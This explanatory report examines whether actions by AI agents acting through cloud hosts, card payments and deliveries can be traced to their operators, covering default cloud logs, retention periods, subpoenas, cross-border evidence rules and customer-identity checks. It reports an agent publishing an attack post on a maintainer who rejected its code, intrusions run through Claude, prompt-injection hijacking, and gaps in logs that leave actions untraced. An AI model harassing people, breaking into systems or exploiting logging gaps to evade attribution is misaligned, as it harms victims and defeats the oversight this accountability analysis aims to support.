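# Whether AI agents acting through cloud, payment and delivery services can be traced

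## What does it mean to trace an action by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. It can use these tools to rent a server, pay a bill or order goods, much as a person would. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the accounts it uses. Many agents send each step of a task over the internet to a model vendor, the company that runs the model. Tracing an agent's action, also called attribution, means linking it to an account and then to the person or organisation responsible for it.

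Some people claim that an AI system could act through ordinary commercial services and leave no trail leading to anyone. The idea is easy to understand, since software has no face for a camera to record, one program can act from many places at once, and an account can be under any name its holder typed in. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for agents, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. They say starting a new instance (a fresh running copy of a model) is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity, though this is a figure of speech, not a measurement. They also argue that anyone who uses agents risks liability for what the agents do, so even a well-meaning user has some reason to prefer that those actions be hard to trace.

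In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh described an AI agent that had attacked him as "untraceable, unaccountable" in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. He had turned down a code contribution from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on a software package called OpenClaw. Shambaugh was more worried about scale. In The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he warned that a person who could once harass a handful of people could reach thousands by running a hundred agents.

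### What a trace can establish

"Tracing the agent" can mean finding any of three things, each of which can be found without the others. The acting account is the customer account, card or login used to carry out the action. The responsible party is the person or organisation behind that account. The model session is the series of calls to a model, made through a particular account at a particular vendor, that produced the decision to act.

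Shambaugh knew from the start which account had acted. He and a reader charted its public activity and found that it had run for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack on him eight hours in. None of this identified the operator or the model. The operator came forward in mid-February, but anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. In a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator explains that the agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it did. Shambaugh could only guess what had happened. He put 75% on the agent having written the post without instruction, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human posing as an AI. The providers' logs for those 59 hours would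 be the obvious place to look for an answer, but he had only the GitHub activity.

The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) describes a break-in at several Mexican government bodies. Someone used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to run thousands of commands on government networks, including those of the federal tax authority and the electoral institute. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, but the person using them was still unknown when the article appeared in late February. Gambit, the security firm that found the intrusion, had not attributed it to any group.

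An organisation can also come under suspicion before anyone has identified the session responsible. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause sign-ups. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, recounts that independent researchers later linked the attack to agents run by OpenAI because package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. That evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has said that it is investigating. If the link holds up, the operator and the model vendor are the same company, which is unusual. In ordinary commerce, a shop may know its customer's name without knowing that an AI model chose the items.

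A model's name is less useful for tracing an action than any of these. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity for autonomous agents, classes a model's version tag and the hash of its weights (a short code computed from the model's parameters) as "partial identifiers", because every agent built from the same release can share them. They narrow the search but don't identify a single agent. Arbel and his co-authors make the same point with an invented case set in 2030, in which a household's agents stray onto a defence contractor's network. The logs show that one agent identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". That points to Anthropic, which presumably didn't order the intrusion, but it doesn't show which of several users and services had been prompting the agent.

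Tracing an agent's action to a named person or company may not identify who is responsible for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability of this kind as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to "a definite legal principal", but warns that this principal may be a straw man standing in for someone else. A trace can also lead to an honest operator whose agent was hijacked. If a web page contains hidden instructions that take over a browsing agent, the account still belongs to the operator, but the immediate cause of the harm is whoever wrote the page.

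How far a trace has to go depends on what it is for. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents. A vendor that wants to suspend an agent needs to identify only the session, but a court needs a name. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two United States senators announced on 1 October 2026, could expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability, so a case under it might well depend on identifying both.

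Arbel and colleagues make a related distinction between "thin" identity, which ties an agent's action to a human principal, and "thick" identity, which sorts agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Copying, merging and vanishing mainly undermine thick identity. They regard thin identity as the more familiar problem, comparable to the know-your-customer (KYC) checks a bank uses to establish who a customer is. They think the law of agency, corporations and conspiracy already offers tools for it, though they expect people to obstruct efforts to establish it. Finding out who bought a server is a question of thin identity, so if a hundred copies of a model spend from one card, the purchases still lead to one cardholder.

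### An example: a server, a card and a parcel

Suppose an agent rents a server, pays for it by card and then orders a device for delivery. The host rents out the server, the network operator carries the server's traffic, and the card issuer is the bank that supplied the card. The table lists the records that each would normally hold, though the details vary by company and country.

| Step | Records held by the services | Records held by the model vendor |
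|---|---|---|
| The agent rents a server | Host: the customer account and an audit log, a time-stamped record of who or what did which operation. Network operator: which internet addresses exchanged traffic, and when | The calls in which the model chose the server and filled in the form, with the time and the vendor account |
| The agent pays by card | Card issuer: the cardholder, the amount, the time and the payee. Host, as payee: the invoice and payment reference | The calls that led to the payment |
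| The agent orders a device | Merchant: the buyer's account, the item and the delivery address. Card issuer: the charge. Carrier: the parcel number, the address and the time of delivery | The calls in which the model chose the item and entered the address |

The same payment reference appears in the host's and the card issuer's records, and the same parcel number appears in the merchant's and the carrier's. An investigator can use a subpoena, warrant or production order to make each company hand over its records, and can follow these references from one company to the next.

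The services' records contain no comparable link to the model vendor. The vendor's log may well contain the merchant's order number, because the agent had to read the confirmation page. But the merchant cannot tell from the order whether a model was involved or which vendor to ask.

The vendor's column also requires a vendor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, without oversight by the original developer. If an agent is self-hosted, meaning its model runs on machines its operator controls, the vendor's column is empty, but the host, the bank and the carrier still have their records.

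### Evidence in separate hands

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) write, "Agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans." Agents act through many of the same accounts, networks and communications systems as people, and leave many of the same records. According to the paper, tracing an action to its operator is difficult because different parties hold the evidence connecting the two.

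An affected service can see the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but not the vendor, session or vendor account behind them. The vendor can log the input, output, time, session and account for each call, but it cannot see what the agent then did in the world or what the operator did to the text before the call. If someone complains that an agent attacked a website at noon, the vendor has no efficient way to find the session responsible among all those it was serving at the time. Chocron and colleagues propose linking actions to sessions with canaries, which are distinctive signals placed in content that the agent will read. The vendor can then search its logs for these signals.

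They concede that human attackers create the same difficulty, but agents also act quickly across many systems at once and can cause harm that no operator intended. In one of their examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service. The company sees the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, and the operator may not know that anything is wrong. Shambaugh faced a similar problem when he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs.

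The comparison with people is sound, but people who open accounts with false details can be quite hard to find, and whatever helps them would also help an agent's operator. How reassuring the argument is therefore depends on how well each service checks its customers. It is more persuasive for the server and the parcel than for the blog post. A new instance of a model costs almost nothing, but another server needs an account that someone pays for, and another parcel needs a delivery address. Copying a model helps its operator more where accounts are free. Chocron and colleagues, for example, describe a single adversary using an agent to maintain hundreds of online personas.

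### Untraced and untraceable

An action is untraceable when no sufficient record of it exists. If the records exist but nobody has linked them, the action is only untraced. The two look the same to the victim, which partly explains why people call untraced actions untraceable.

Chocron and colleagues open their paper by stating that harmful behaviour by agents "cannot be reliably traced" to the account that deployed them. Later they write that existing methods are good enough for any single incident. Investigators can work their way back to the operator or the vendor using legal process and records from platforms, infrastructure companies and payment services. The two statements are consistent because, in their view, most of these actions could be traced but are not. They write that the limit is "throughput, not feasibility", because every incident needs its own investigation across several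 organisations.

Chocron and colleagues support this with an analogy to software vulnerabilities. Reports of new vulnerabilities to the public catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The United States standards institute NIST, which adds analysis to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew. Chocron and colleagues also cite the consultancy Gartner's projection that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. These figures make it plausible that case-by-case work will fall behind, but they do not measure how often investigators fail to trace an agent. The paper also gives no success rate for the investigations it calls sufficient.

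When Shambaugh called MJ Rathbun untraceable, nobody had traced it, but tracing it may have been possible. The operator described using a virtual machine, a set of accounts and several model providers, any of which could have left records that Shambaugh could not see. The operator came forward voluntarily, so the case doesn't show whether those records would have led to a name.

Companies delete logs after a set time, called the retention period, and the canary proposal assumes that the vendor's log is "time-bounded". An action that an investigator could have traced in March may therefore be untraceable by June if nobody asks for the logs before they are deleted.

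### Tracing and stopping

Finding out who is behind an agent and stopping it can each happen without the other. Anthropic cut off the accounts in the Mexican case without the user being publicly identified. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an intrusion by agents in July 2026 before it learned that they were OpenAI's. In the MJ Rathbun case, everyone could see which GitHub account was acting, but the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh. The account went quiet only around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

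Tracing an action is also separate from stopping it when an agent rents a server or orders a device. A host that receives a complaint can switch off the server without knowing who rented it. An investigator who identifies the device's buyer a month later has a complete trace, but too late to stop the delivery.

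## What do cloud providers record about activity on their servers, and who can obtain it?

A cloud provider rents out computing power, usually as virtual machines, which are computers created in software that share physical hardware. When an agent rents one, the provider's billing system records the account name, contact details, payment method and invoices. The provider's network systems record which internet address each machine had and when. A management log records operations that create, change or delete something, such as starting a machine or granting a permission. A data-access log records activity inside a resource, such as reading a stored file. A network flow log records which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much, but not what they sent.

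Providers need the billing and address records to run their business. Customers can do without most of the logs, and storing them costs money, so many are off unless the customer asks for them.

### Default settings and retention periods

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all log management operations by default. Every AWS account has a searchable record of the past 90 days of these operations, which the customer can't alter, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Google writes its equivalent, the Admin Activity log, even if the customer disables the logging service, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. It keeps this log for a fixed 400 days, according to Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*. Microsoft deletes each entry in Azure's log after 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*.

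| Log | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management operations | On by default; 90 days | Always on; 400 days | On by default; 90 days |
| Access to data | Customer must switch it on and choose the storage | Off by default, except for the BigQuery database service; 30 days unless the customer changes it | Customer must switch it on and choose the storage |
| Network flows | Customer must switch it on and choose the storage | Customer must switch it on; 30 days unless the customer changes it | Customer must switch it on and choose the storage |

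With only the default logs, an investigator can learn that someone created a server or changed a permission, but usually not which files they read. Azure, for example, treats fetching a password from a key vault as activity inside a resource, so Microsoft logs it for the customer only if the customer has set up that logging. AWS can charge extra for logging this kind of activity.

Some records of agents' activity are also off by default, including Google's logs of calls to its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard way for agents to call outside tools, and Google classes these logs as data-access logs. An agent that starts a machine through one of these servers should still leave an Admin Activity entry, since Google writes one when a call changes a resource's configuration. But with the default settings, there may be no separate record that the request came through a tool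 interface made for agents.

Flow logs can be incomplete even when they are turned on. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, Google records only a sample of packets, and busy connections are more likely to appear in it. The customer can't change the main sampling rate, and one of the two ways of setting up the logs discards half of the entries by default. The logs can therefore provide good evidence that two machines exchanged traffic, but only weak evidence that they didn't.

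Sign-in records can expire much sooner. Microsoft keeps sign-in records from Entra ID, its login service, for seven days on the free tier and 30 days on the paid tiers, and upgrading doesn't restore expired ones. A free-tier customer who notices a strange server two weeks after it was created can still look up which identity created it, but the sign-in records from that day will be gone unless the customer archived them.

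### Customer logs and provider records

Customers control the optional logs, including where to store them and when to delete them. In a Google Cloud project, they can choose to keep most logs for between one and 3,650 days. Customers can also copy the compulsory logs into their own storage, where those using Azure can keep them for up to 12 years. This control is useful to a company that wants to investigate its own agents, but a customer who plans to do harm has little reason to collect the evidence.

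Cloud providers keep billing, account and IP address records for their own purposes, and customers can't switch them off. AWS, for example, has charged by the hour for public IPv4 addresses since February 2024, so it has a commercial reason to record which account held each one and for how long. Providers publish less about how long they keep these records than about the logs they offer to customers. Tax and accounting rules usually require companies to keep invoices for years, so the payer's details are likely to outlast the technical logs.

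The owner of a website that the server attacks normally can't see either set of records. If the owner reports the server's address to the host, the host won't ordinarily say who rented the server.

### From an address to a payer

Suppose the agent's rented server tries to break into a company's website. The website's log contains the source address 203.0.113.25, the source port 50122 (a number that distinguishes one connection from others at the same address) and the time, 14:03:20 UTC on 15 June. An investigator who can obtain the cloud provider's records would work backwards from these details.

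1. The address leads to the provider. Regional internet registries publish which organisation holds each block of addresses, and the large cloud companies publish their own ranges.
2. The address and time lead to the machine. Providers reassign public addresses, so 203.0.113.25 may belong to another customer an hour later. The host looks up which machine held it at 14:03:20.
3. The machine leads to a temporary credential, a digital key that expires after minutes or hours. The management log shows which credential the agent used to create the machine, and an earlier entry may show which user or program requested that credential.
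4. The credential leads to the customer account under which the host issued it.
5. The account leads to the payer. The billing records contain a name and a payment method, and the card issuer can identify the cardholder. How far an investigator can rely on the account name depends on whether the host checked it.

Flow logs can confirm the second step if the customer switched them on. AWS's *Flow log records* lists fields for the account, the network interface, the addresses and ports at both ends, and the start and end times. But for outgoing IPv4 traffic, the source field contains the machine's private address, which works only inside the customer's network. The website's log contains the public address, so an investigator also needs the host's address records or has to match the two logs by destination, port and time.

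The third step depends heavily on timing. If the agent created the machine on 1 March, the default AWS and Azure logs no longer contain the creation event by 15 June, 106 days later, even if the machine is still running. Microsoft warns that only its activity log records who created a resource. Google Cloud would keep the entry until April of the following year. Without the creation event, the host can still trace the machine directly to the account that pays for it, but may be unable to tell which user or program within that account created it.

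The entry for the creation event may also contain the address the request came from. If that address belongs to another rented server, the investigator may need to repeat the same steps with a second host.

### Shared addresses and shared credentials

Machines that have only private addresses can share one public address through a network address translation (NAT) gateway, which forwards their traffic. Websites receive the gateway's address for all of them. If one customer owns all the machines, that address can still be traced to the customer's account, but it doesn't identify the machine. AWS leaves the machine field blank in flow records for a NAT gateway. Another field can hold the original source address, but the default format omits both fields, so the customer must have chosen a custom format beforehand. Logs from the machines' own network interfaces can also show which machine sent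 the traffic, if the customer collected them.

Tracing a connection is harder when the machines sharing an address belong to different customers, as they do behind a commercial proxy or on many mobile networks. The company that runs the shared address may need the source port to tell the connections apart. The Internet Engineering Task Force has recommended since 2011 that internet-facing servers log the source port and an accurate time. If the website didn't log the port, the investigator may be left with several possible customers instead of one.

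When a machine inside Google's network has no public IP address and calls a service in another organisation, Google Cloud's audit logs show a generic label instead of the machine's address. For successful calls, the logs normally still include the caller's account email, with exceptions for some services, so the call can still be traced to an account.

When a credential is shared, the log may show clearly which address a call came from but not who made it. Suppose four agents and an engineer all use the same service account, an identity meant for programs, and one of them starts the attacking server. The log shows the same name for all five. A prosecutor can still find out whose account it was, but the company that owns the account may be unable to tell which agent was at fault, or whether the engineer did it. If a thief used the credential, the name in the log is the victim's, and investigators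 need other evidence, such as the address from which the thief made the calls.

### Delegation and short-lived machines

Cloud logs work best when a person or program calls a service directly, but an agent may call it through a sub-agent that uses a tool. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows B's request but not that A started the task or that the system chose the add-on while running.

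Two measures have been proposed for how well a log records the chain from whatever carried out an action back to the person or organisation that began the task. Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions for which the log recovers the entire chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the log recovers per action, counting back from whatever carried out the action and stopping at the first gap.

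Here is an invented log of five actions:

| Action | Full chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a server | agent, operator | 2 of 2 |
| Pay for it | agent, operator | 2 of 2 |
| Open a network port | sub-agent, agent, operator | 1 of 3 |
| Copy a file | tool, sub-agent, agent, operator | 2 of 4 |
| Delete a file | tool, sub-agent, agent, operator | 1 of 4 |

The log recovers the whole chain for two of the five actions, so attribution completeness is 2/5, or 40%. It recovers eight links in total, so chain depth is 8/5, or 1.6. A perfect log would have recovered 15 links, for a depth of 3. Depth can be misleading without completeness. If every chain had four links and the log always recovered only the first three, depth would also be 3, but completeness would be zero because the log would never reach the operator.

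Completeness can also be low when the operator is easy to find. Suppose the log entry for the deleted file identifies the tool and the account holder but neither agent. The count stops after the tool, so the action scores one link out of four even though the account holder is known.

Better logging as agents act would help with only part of this. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed records of them. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is not much of an obstacle. But the records identified only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation.

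The researchers also tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text after the logs are gone, by placing statistical signals in the text each agent generates. With all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed 21% to 24% of the output to the correct agent, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The researchers developed these tools themselves and had not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

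*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes "trace trees", which are meant to preserve attribution as work passes from one agent to another. Besanson tested the wider SARC framework on a simulated purchasing task and cautions that the results don't estimate how it would perform in real use. Any such scheme is harder to apply across company boundaries, because every company in the chain has to pass on the identifiers.

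Companies may be giving agents broad access before solving this problem. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports on a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which found that businesses let agents change code and live systems but can't trace or quickly stop them. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with the gaps in default logging.

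Agents can also create and discard machines quickly. A sub-agent might start a machine, run a job for ten minutes and then delete the machine, along with any logs on its disk. The management log still records the creation and deletion, but the provider may soon give the machine's public address to another customer. If a website logged that address with a clock that was off by a few minutes, its record could point to the wrong customer. When Google Cloud automatically adds machines to meet demand, it logs a system event that no user directly triggered. To find who was responsible, an investigator has to look for the earlier log entry showing who set up the automatic scaling.

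Searching can also be slow. AWS's basic event history covers one account and one Region (a geographical group of data centres) at a time. A customer whose agents had used three accounts in each of five Regions would need 15 separate searches, unless it had set up a combined log beforehand.

### How investigators obtain the records

Some logs last only days or weeks, so investigators may need to act before they have enough evidence for a court order. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a government agency send the provider a preservation request without going to a judge. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. The request doesn't give the agency access to the records or recover any that the provider has already deleted.

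The agency can get basic subscriber records with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. Under the Act, these records include the customer's name and address, session times, length of service, temporary network addresses, and means of payment, including any card or bank account number. The agency generally needs a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" to get more detailed non-content records, such as logs of account activity. It generally needs a warrant, which requires probable cause, to get the contents of the server's disk. The agency can therefore often trace a network address to whoever paid for the server with a subpoena alone, but it needs stronger evidence to see what the AI agent did on the server.

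A private victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the cloud provider. The US Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give a private party subscriber records, but generally not the contents of a customer's files. An honest customer whose agent went wrong can hand over its own logs.

### Records held in other countries

Who can obtain a server's records often depends more on which country has authority over the company that runs it than on where the server is. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control even if it stores the data abroad. Investigators still need the same subpoena, order or warrant as they would for data stored in the United States. The Act also permits agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to US providers, and the United States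 has them with the United Kingdom and Australia.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets authorities in one participating state order a provider's establishment or legal representative in another to produce data, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, which they can extend by 30 days, or longer if they confirm that they have requested the data.

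Under the regulation, a prosecutor investigating any criminal offence can order a provider to hand over subscriber data, including billing and payment details. Orders for content, and for most traffic data that goes beyond identifying a user, need a judge or court. They are generally available only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for certain crimes, including some cybercrimes. An order for content may still conflict with US law, which restricts US providers from disclosing content to foreign governments that have no CLOUD Act agreement. The provider can object, and a court in the country that issued the order may have to resolve the conflict.

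Even ten days can be a long time if the agent worked through several hosts. Suppose the first host's records lead to a second host, and the second's to a third. If the first two each take the full ten days to provide their records, the investigator learns of the third only after 20 days. If the third host keeps logs for 30 days, it would delete the relevant entries within the next ten days, so the investigator would need to send a preservation order at once.

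If the host has no presence in a cooperating country, investigators usually have to ask the host's government for help. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty open to countries beyond Europe, lets members ask one another to preserve data quickly while they prepare a formal request. For countries outside the convention, investigators may have to rely on another treaty or on goodwill. The formal process for obtaining evidence from another country, called mutual legal assistance, takes ten months on average, according to the European Commission. AWS and Azure would have deleted their default management logs long before then unless someone had preserved them.

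A government may also refuse or never reply. As long as the host keeps sufficient records, the agent's action can still be traced in principle, but that makes little practical difference to an investigator who can't obtain them. The investigator can still ask for payment records from a card issuer in a cooperating country, traffic records from the networks that connect the host to the rest of the internet, or login records from an email provider. Without the host's records, it may be hard to show which customer was using the address at the time, so these other records are most useful when the investigator already has a suspect.

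## Do cloud providers have to know who their customers are?

No general law in the United States or the European Union makes a cloud provider check that the name on an ordinary server account is real, though a provider that receives legal process must hand over the subscriber records it holds. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring identity checks for foreign customers in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have made the rule final. US rules do now call for customer checks involving large quantities of advanced AI chips, which most agents don't need to rent. Some hosts ask for identity documents even when the law doesn't require it, because fraudulent customers cost them money.

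### What hosts ask for at sign-up

In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the cloud industry how it identified customers. Commenters replied that providers had no uniform set of questions but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

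An email address shows only that someone can read a mailbox. A payment card shows that someone has a working card number, but the host may never compare the name on the account with an identity document. Banks do have to verify who their customers are, so a host that takes card payments in effect relies on the bank's identity check. That check is little help if the customer uses a stolen card, takes over another person's cloud account, or pays from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody has linked to a person.

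An AI agent can fill in this kind of form, open the confirmation email and enter a card number as easily as a person can. An identity check with a document and a live photograph is harder to pass without a human being, but it happens only once. The agent can then use the account alone, so the check can tie the account to a person without establishing who or what is using it later.

Hetzner, a large German host, has adopted identity checks supplied by iDenfy, according to The Paypers' *Hetzner integrates iDenfy KYC for cloud onboarding verification*. A new customer submits a government identity document and takes a selfie. Software examines the face, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and compares the document with more than 3,000 known types. Specialists review irregular cases. iDenfy claims an accuracy of 99.8%, but a single accuracy figure is little guide to how many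 impostors get through. If 20 of every 10,000 applicants were impostors, a system that accepted everybody would also be 99.8% accurate.

Hosts have a commercial reason to pay for checks on who their customers are. One fraudulent customer can get a host's IP addresses put on blocklists, which other networks use to refuse traffic. Honest customers' messages or connections may then fail.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

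The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed in January 2021, told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told it to extend the rules to foreign resellers and to the training of large AI models. The department argued that attackers rented US servers, abandoned them quickly and moved to new ones. Some bought through foreign resellers that might not track identity at all, so investigators might get little information even with a valid subpoena.

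The rule would have applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The department read this broadly to include free trials, virtual private servers, whole physical machines, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. It excluded domain name registration.

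Any US person selling such a service would have counted as a provider, including a company that only resold another provider's servers, but a US company's foreign subsidiary would not have counted. The proposal would have reached foreign resellers indirectly, by requiring US providers to ensure that these resellers ran identity checks. Without that requirement, an investigator might trace an address to a well-run American host and find that its customer was a reseller that did not know who was using the machine.

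Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a copy of the text in a database of AI laws and policies, lists what the program had to collect from a foreign customer:

- a full legal or business name
- a street address and the places from which the customer would use the service
- an email address and telephone number
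- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address
- the internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

A company would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controlled it or held at least 25% of it. The provider would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. AWS and Azure keep management logs for only 90 days by default, so the provider would often still have had the customer's verified name after the evidence of what the customer did was gone.

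Before opening an account, the provider also had to verify the customer's details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It could use documents, other methods such as comparing the details with outside records, or both. It also had to set rules for when it would refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account if it remained unsure. The department decided against requiring national identification numbers after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

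Providers would have had to use reasonable diligence to verify a customer's claim to be a US person, but the rest of the rule would not have applied to accounts held entirely by US persons. This exemption made sense for an order about foreign attackers, but it would have left a large gap in tracing agents in general, because an agent's operator may well be American. The rule also defined the customer as the individual or entity that contracts with the provider, so the check would have identified the operator but would not have shown whether an agent was using the account.

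#### Training reports, exemptions and special measures

The proposal would also have required providers to report to the government when they knew that a deal with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the department could infer from wilful blindness. The report had to identify the foreign person and disclose the training run. The department left the technical threshold for later. These reports would have had little to do with most agents, because someone who rented a server to run an agent on an existing model would not have been training one.

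A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks for itself, for a type of account or for a foreign reseller. It had to show that it followed security best practices to deter abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that they defeated the purpose of the order. The Secretary of Commerce would also have gained the power to impose "special measures", which could bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country that was a significant source of attacks through US servers.

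#### What became of the proposal

The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). It expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. In March 2025 AGORA still listed the rule as proposed, and no final rule appears to have followed.

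The 2024 proposed rule has lost part of its legal basis. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had told the Commerce Department to require reports on AI training and customer checks by foreign resellers. He did not revoke the 2021 order at the time, so the department could still have pursued identity checks for foreign customers. Instead, its 2026 customer-check rules rely on export-control law. Because the 2024 rule was only proposed, it places no duties on cloud providers, whether it is dormant or has been formally withdrawn.

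### Customer checks for advanced chips

Export controls on chips first covered sales and have gradually extended to rentals. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned companies that they could face enforcement for giving a customer access to advanced chips if they knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use them to train AI models for parties based in China or certain other countries (Mondaq, *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

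Customer checks became a condition of some export licences in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau would be refused. The Bureau now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The exporter has to obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for preventing prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. It also has to list the intended remote users who are in, or belong to companies based in, eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran.

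A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country on a US arms-embargo list that includes China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts renting its chips to such companies after the sale, it needs permission for the change of use.

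The bureau expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including checks on who owns its customers. If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve that red flag before going ahead. Since the rule also covers access through intermediaries, suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. That period ends on 17 February 2027.

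The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. A server with eight H200s can run a large open-weight model while using only about 1% of the allowance. An agent that calls a model vendor over the internet can run on an ordinary virtual machine without any such chip.

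The rule also concerns where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, while an investigator would ask something different. A customer can provide those details without anyone comparing a face with a passport. The rule may still help investigators indirectly. Its limit applies to restricted companies' combined use, so a foreign data centre has reason to question even small customers who rent its advanced chips. Some of them will be running self-hosted agents, and the data centre's records may then be the best lead to the operator.

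The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not enacted the bill, so the bureau is now claiming an authority it had seemed to think it needed Congress to grant.

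### Rules in Europe and India

EU law has no general equivalent of the 2024 proposal. The e-Evidence Regulation requires providers to hand over data they already hold, but it doesn't require them to collect a verified name. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but its duty to verify customer details applies to businesses that register domain names. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect identifying details from traders who sell through them, but it doesn't require companies that rent out servers to do the same for their customers.

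The Paypers states that identity verification "has become a regulatory requirement across the hosting sector", but it cites no law. Hetzner's check is easier to explain as protection against fraud than as a legal requirement. EU data-protection law also gives hosts a reason to collect less, because they have to show that they need the personal data they collect.

India imposes a general duty on cloud providers to identify their customers. In 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, and to keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves.

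### Small hosts, resellers and Cloudzy

Anyone can open a small hosting business by renting machines or IP addresses from a larger one. Suppose an investigator traces an attack to an IP address that a large host leased to a reseller, and the reseller's only records of its customer are an email address and a cryptocurrency payment. The investigator may learn more from the email service's login records or by tracing the payment. If not, the attack may be untraceable even though every company cooperated.

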